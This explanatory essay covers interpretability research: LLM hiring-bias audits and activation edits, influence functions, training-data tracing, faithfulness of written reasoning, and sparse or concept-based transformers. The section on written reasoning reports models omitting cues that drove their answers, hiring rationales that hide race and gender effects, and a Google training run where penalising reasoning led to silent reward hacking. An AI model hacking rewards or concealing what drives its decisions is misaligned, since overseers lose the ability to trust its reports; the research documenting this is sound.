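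In a simple version of the test, the gap between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points for all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Any gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

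Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Small changes in wording can determine whether an auditor finds a gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the difference between the simple and the realistic test is a problem for any audit.

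### Editing a direction

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by editing the open models' activations. They first ran the models on short artificial descriptions of decisions about people, with race and gender marked. For each attribute, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, rescaled the result and used it as a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along u. During a hiring decision, they changed every activation v, for each attribute, to

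v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, then b is 2. Values of 3.4 and 0.9 along u both become 2, and the rest of each activation vector stays the same. The researchers made this change at every token and in every layer, so later layers received no information from that direction about which group an input belonged to.

After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial texts but worked on real résumés, even those without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so Karvonen and Marks treat the edit's success as their best evidence that the models had inferred race.

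The edit also had side effects, which differed between models. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
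| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias, but this can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Each résumé appeared once for each group, so raising the disadvantaged group to the other's level would increase the average by half the gap. Its 13.5-point increase would require a gap of 27 points, but the largest in the study was about 15. The edit must also have made the model more lenient towards candidates in general.

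### Why a successful edit doesn't identify the cause

The edit shows that the decisions depended on something along the direction u, which may be enough for an employer. It doesn't show why the models favoured Black and female candidates, or why they did so only in realistic settings. Similarly, an employer who removes names from applications can end discrimination based on names without learning why the recruiters discriminated.

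The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language wasn't the cause. Post-training might have made the models overcompensate when a prompt mentions discrimination, or the training text might contain some other association. The edit that removed the gap would have worked in each case, so its success can't help us choose between these explanations.

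The direction u is also ambiguous, because subtracting averages captures everything that differed between the two groups of texts. If the artificial descriptions of one group were also more formal, u would partly represent formality. Several circuits can produce the same behaviour, so an edit that blocks all of them reveals little about how any one works.

To find where such a preference came from, a researcher has to look at the training data. The auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 did this when explanations of the model's activations led them to badly translated training examples. They already had a strong clue, and a researcher without one has to start from the model's output.

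### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought the technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. For a document z and the preference D, the influence is

influence(z) = −∇D · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on z with respect to each parameter, so it describes how training on z would change the model. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data, and describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇D describes how the preference changes with each parameter.

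Suppose a model has a single parameter, D itself, and its training data consists of 1,000 documents with the phrase "The nurse said that", of which 800 continue with "she" and 200 with "he". After training, D is ln 4, or 1.39, and H is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The slope of the loss is −0.2 for a "she" document and 0.8 for a "he" document, so their influences are 0.2/0.16 = 1.25 and −0.8/0.16 = −5.

Removing a document reduces its weight by one thousandth. The formula therefore predicts that D will fall by 0.00125 without one of the "she" documents and rise by 0.005 without one of the "he" documents. Retraining gives D values of ln(799/200) and ln(800/199), almost exactly as predicted. Each "he" document has four times as much influence as a "she" document because the model gives "he" a lower probability. The estimate is less accurate for larger changes. If we remove 100 "he" documents, the formula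 predicts a rise of 0.5, but the actual rise is ln 8 − ln 4, or 0.69.

Nobody can calculate H directly for a real model. GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters, so H would have about 14 quadrillion entries. Researchers approximate H with smaller matrices for each layer, compress the slopes by random projection, or leave H out and compare the slopes of the document and the output. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used the first of these methods to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

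### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that a small change in the data moves this minimum slightly. Training of large models stops before that point. Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change an output more than removing a document does.

The direct way to check influence estimates is to train many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, the researcher adds up the estimated influences of its documents, then checks whether these totals correctly predict how the models' outputs rank. In 2022 Bae and colleagues found that influence functions for neural networks are often poor at predicting the effect of retraining without an example. They are better at predicting how a finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example less well while keeping its weights and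 other predictions nearly the same. This is useful to know, but it is different from the example's effect during training.

Ilyas and Engstrom wrote in 2025 that existing methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of actual retraining. Their method, MAGIC, follows the effect of each example through the whole training run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Its predictions came very close to the results of retraining. However, it needs a separate calculation through the training run for each output it explains, which would take an extremely large amount of computation for the pre-training of a large assistant.

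Retraining, where it is affordable, can show that a group of documents caused a bias. It doesn't show what in the documents caused it, and a reader may be unable to see this either, as in subliminal learning.

### Why a match is not a cause

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a simpler approach. It searches all the training data of the institute's OLMo models, trillions of tokens, for long passages that match a model's output word for word, and within seconds shows the documents that contain them. This can reveal that a model has copied a sentence or repeated a claim from a particular website.

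The tool's developers warn against treating the matching documents as causes. In the example of the 1,000 documents, a search for "The nurse said that she" would return the 800 "she" documents. Removing any one of them would hardly change D, because the other 799 strengthen the same association. The search would miss the "he" documents, each of which influences the output more. It would also miss a text about midwives and their daughters that strengthens the association in different words.

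A match between a model's output and its training data shows that the text was available to the model during training. If a sentence appears nowhere in the data, the model can't have copied it verbatim from there.

### What models write about their decisions

A model's written reasoning can leave out a bias that affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined explanations from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in settings where the models' decisions differed by race or gender. They searched the texts for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no explanation that mentioned either attribute as a reason.

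The researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, which favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points in one setting. They read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no mention of race or gender.

In one of these cases, the model accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". Both explanations noted 20 years of experience, an electrical engineering degree and a military background, but the model wrote that Williams's skills were transferable and that the same background might keep Baker out of the top tier. Either explanation would sound reasonable to someone who saw only that one. A single reversal might have an incidental cause, such as an unusual response to a particular name, so the systematic gap across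 all the résumés is stronger evidence that the reasoning left something out.

Tests with planted cues measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits a cue that influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases in which a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The researchers knew which cues to look for because they had planted them, whereas nobody has a list of the cues that might have mattered in an ordinary decision.

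Karvonen and Marks suggest that how well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer depends on the type of task. If a model needs intermediate steps to solve a difficult problem, it has to write them down, so its text is more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. But it can judge a résumé without writing any steps and then produce a reason that fits the decision. This is plausible, and would mean that written reasoning is least reliable for quick judgements about people. Its reliability is also difficult to measure, and Sun proposes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness can be trusted.

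### Penalising what a model admits

Training can make omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

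Suppose hacks increased by the same 26 percent as the signs of hacking. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a great improvement, while silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

This was a small training run and not part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

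Written reasoning that cites a cue as a factor in the decision is therefore useful evidence, because investigators then know which cue to test. If the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, that is much weaker evidence that the cue had no effect. If a developer penalised a hiring model for mentioning race, its explanations might never mention race while the racial gap in its decisions stayed as large as before. Investigators could still find the gap by comparing the model's decisions on paired résumés.

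## Does building in more structure make a transformer easier to explain?

If weak built-in assumptions make transformers hard to explain, a network with more built-in structure should be easier to explain. Comparing the two is fair only if they perform equally well, because there is less to explain in a model that can do less.

A first test is to compare transformers with convolutional and recurrent networks, whose designs assume more about the data. Researchers have also built transformers with constraints meant to make them easier to interpret. Some limit how many parts of the network can interact, and others base their predictions on named concepts.

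### Older networks with stronger priors

Researchers had some success explaining the older designs. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of a convolutional network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In the 1990s, researchers described small recurrent networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they process input. The recurrent design suits this approach because the network's entire memory is in one vector.

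These successes covered selected neurons or very small networks. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network too, and the changes that Cammarata credits with making its last layer readable did not involve locality. Recurrence may have made one kind of explanation worse, since attention agreed less with gradients in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM than in their simpler network.

A convolutional prior determines which part of the input a filter processes, but the filter still learns what to detect there. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (Mialon, 2022) went further by replacing some learned parameters with known mathematical functions, partly because many of those functions are interpretable.

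### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) added a different kind of structure by training small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. This constraint leaves each neuron with only a few connections, but it builds in no assumptions about code or language.

After every training step, their program kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models also had one dense part, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few remaining weights didn't have to store this information.

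The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens. In one, it had to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and in another, it had to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. A loss of 0.15 on every example would mean that the model gives the right token a probability of 86 percent.

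The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. By this measure, added structure made the models easier to explain. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its total size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, though Gao and colleagues haven't managed to preserve the benefit beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

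### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one. In the circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one, two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark. Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The opening mark then gets a weight of 0.98. If the mark's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. A positive output raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the logit of the single closing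 mark.

The circuit has nine connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels (single entries of the head's key and value vectors) have 41 connections in total, most of them outside the circuit. Only some of the components keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends almost evenly to all the preceding text and averages a signal for opening brackets, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. After 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two.

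Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction on the complete model. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error in the sparse model, which then closed a flat list with two brackets. These tests are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had used to find it. However, the researchers had picked three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

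### A small circuit can misrepresent the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, most clearly on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

In one check, the circuit had to produce "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, instead of the natural "he" and "she". The model had never learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the real task. The search had created this behaviour by choosing what to delete from the model.

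Another task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun from the gender of the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the examples used for the search, it can also choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right in 81 percent of those cases.

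Drori's results show that a small, readable circuit in a sparse model can still be unfaithful. They don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong, because Drori set deleted components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. A reader commenting on the post suggests deleting varying or adversarially chosen sets of components, so that a circuit can't depend on one favorable combination of deletions.

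### Single weights and neurons

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. To count as an explanation, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight where the rule applies had to recover at least 75 percent of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The rule had to meet these requirements reliably on text that the language model hadn't seen.

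By this standard, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had an explanation, compared with 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model and 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture. Sparsity helped considerably, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no explanation. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most refer to a single token, so they would miss a weight whose role depends on the meaning of a longer passage.

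In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Each layer of their model has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at any token. A language model described 100 of these neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would fire. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons reached only 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from sparsity.

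A direct comparison of a sparse and a dense model at equal performance supports the claim that added structure can make a transformer easier to explain. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss, and both were small models trained on children's stories. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrower dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, so compression produced polysemantic neurons in at least this case.

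In an earlier attempt in 2022, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the inputs to a layer's neurons by their softmax, so that strong neurons suppressed weak ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. More neurons became readable, but the weak ones still carried mixtures of features, and the rescaling step that followed could amplify them again. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress information, and that the compression can reappear elsewhere.

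### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck makes a model readable more directly. The model first scores its input on named concepts, then predicts from those scores, often by taking a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues proposed this design for classifiers in 2020. A hiring system might score an application on "relevant experience" and "required degree" and calculate its decision from these two scores.

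The scores can contain more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a man and a woman have the same experience, but the system gives the man 0.9 for "relevant experience" and the woman 0.8. If the final sum multiplies this score by 2, the man gets an advantage of 0.2. An explanation that attributes the advantage to experience correctly describes the calculation, but the score also contains information about gender.

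Training can cause leakage because it favors any information that improves the model's final prediction. A developer can require a concept's score to match human labels, but small differences within the permitted range may still carry other information. The named structure is then part of the computation, but the names don't fully describe what it does.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

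In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They used language models to help compile more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of training text with those concepts.

They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effects of interventions. If it attributes 1.5 of a word's logit to the concept "medicine", removing the concept should lower the logit by about 1.5. The second, validity, is that training included that kind of intervention, so the model's response isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

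To meet the second condition for words in the prompt, the researchers made Steerling-8B a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, so masking a word to test its importance gives it a familiar kind of input. But the researchers calculate importance by averaging slopes at points between the mask's embedding and the word's. Training included both ends of this path but not the blends in between, so the method doesn't fully meet their own condition.

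For concepts, they split the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the active named concepts, u is a similar sum of concepts the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. Since the model's last step is linear, every logit is also a sum of three terms. Removing one concept while holding everything else fixed changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution.

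This guarantee is limited because ε is defined as h − k − u, so the equation holds for any choice of concepts, including useless ones. Training has to make the concepts useful, and Madsen and colleagues encouraged this by randomly deleting ε and by training the named concepts to match the labels. To limit leakage, they also sometimes replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels. None of this explains how the transformer below computed h, and they say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

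On average, k and u account for 87.6 percent of the total absolute size of the three terms in Steerling-8B. This figure includes the unnamed concepts and ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms. For example, if the three terms are 10, −9 and 1, the first two make up 95 percent of the total absolute size, but the remainder still contributes half of the final logit of 2.

Removing the remainder would have forced every prediction through the concepts. The researchers tried this in a smaller model, but its performance fell so much that they kept the remainder. They also found that changing the concepts in a late checkpoint from the main training run didn't reliably control the model, even though it had the intended structure. They attribute this to the lack of such changes during training.

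### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without concepts, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. They report that the models with concepts performed slightly worse and that the gap didn't grow with scale. This trend may look better than it is because, as they acknowledge, the smallest models with concepts were at a particular disadvantage. The fixed list of concepts takes up 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

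Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance.

Among models with concept modules, larger ones also did better on four measures of interpretability, including how well they recognised concepts and whether a concept's direction favoured related words. These scores can't show how much easier Steerling-8B is to explain than an ordinary model, which has no concept module to measure. To compare the two, people would have to use explanations of each model to predict how it responds to new interventions.

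### The case for and against interpretability by design

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, should use inherently interpretable models. She reasoned that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She also disputed that interpretable models are usually less accurate. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system.

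This argument is strong when a few meaningful facts are enough to make the decision. It is harder to apply to text, because something first has to extract those facts. For example, an employer could have a language model score each applicant's experience and then use a simple rule to decide, but any bias in the score would carry over into the decision.

Madsen and colleagues defend interpretability by design for language models too. They argue that methods applied after training look for structure that training didn't require. Equally accurate models can also have contradictory explanations for the same output, whereas a fixed list of concepts gives every training run the same vocabulary. But two runs could still leak different information through a concept with the same name, so they may not share a mechanism.

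The main objection to sparse weights is their inefficiency. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they think training a leading model this way is infeasible. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the need to train a new model as a disadvantage, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

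Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. This approach could let researchers study the dense model without replacing it, but the translation would also need to be faithful.

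### Scale and the complexity of the task

How hard a transformer is to explain may depend more on its size than on its built-in assumptions. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger models needed far more neurons per token than the smaller ones. But size alone doesn't necessarily make a model harder to explain. Among sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights, the larger ones had smaller circuits and made better predictions. The number of interacting parts may therefore matter more than the total number of parameters.

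The complexity of the task also matters. The components that close quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those that track a variable's type have 100. For nested brackets, the main components have 283, and parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. All of these models were sparse, so weak constraints can't be why some tasks were so much harder to explain than others. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the quotation-mark circuit without examples of the task, but doubt this for the other two circuits.

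The decisions explained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* are very simple. In a comment on the paper's announcement (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They propose building sparse models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to see whether circuits stay small enough to understand as tasks become harder.
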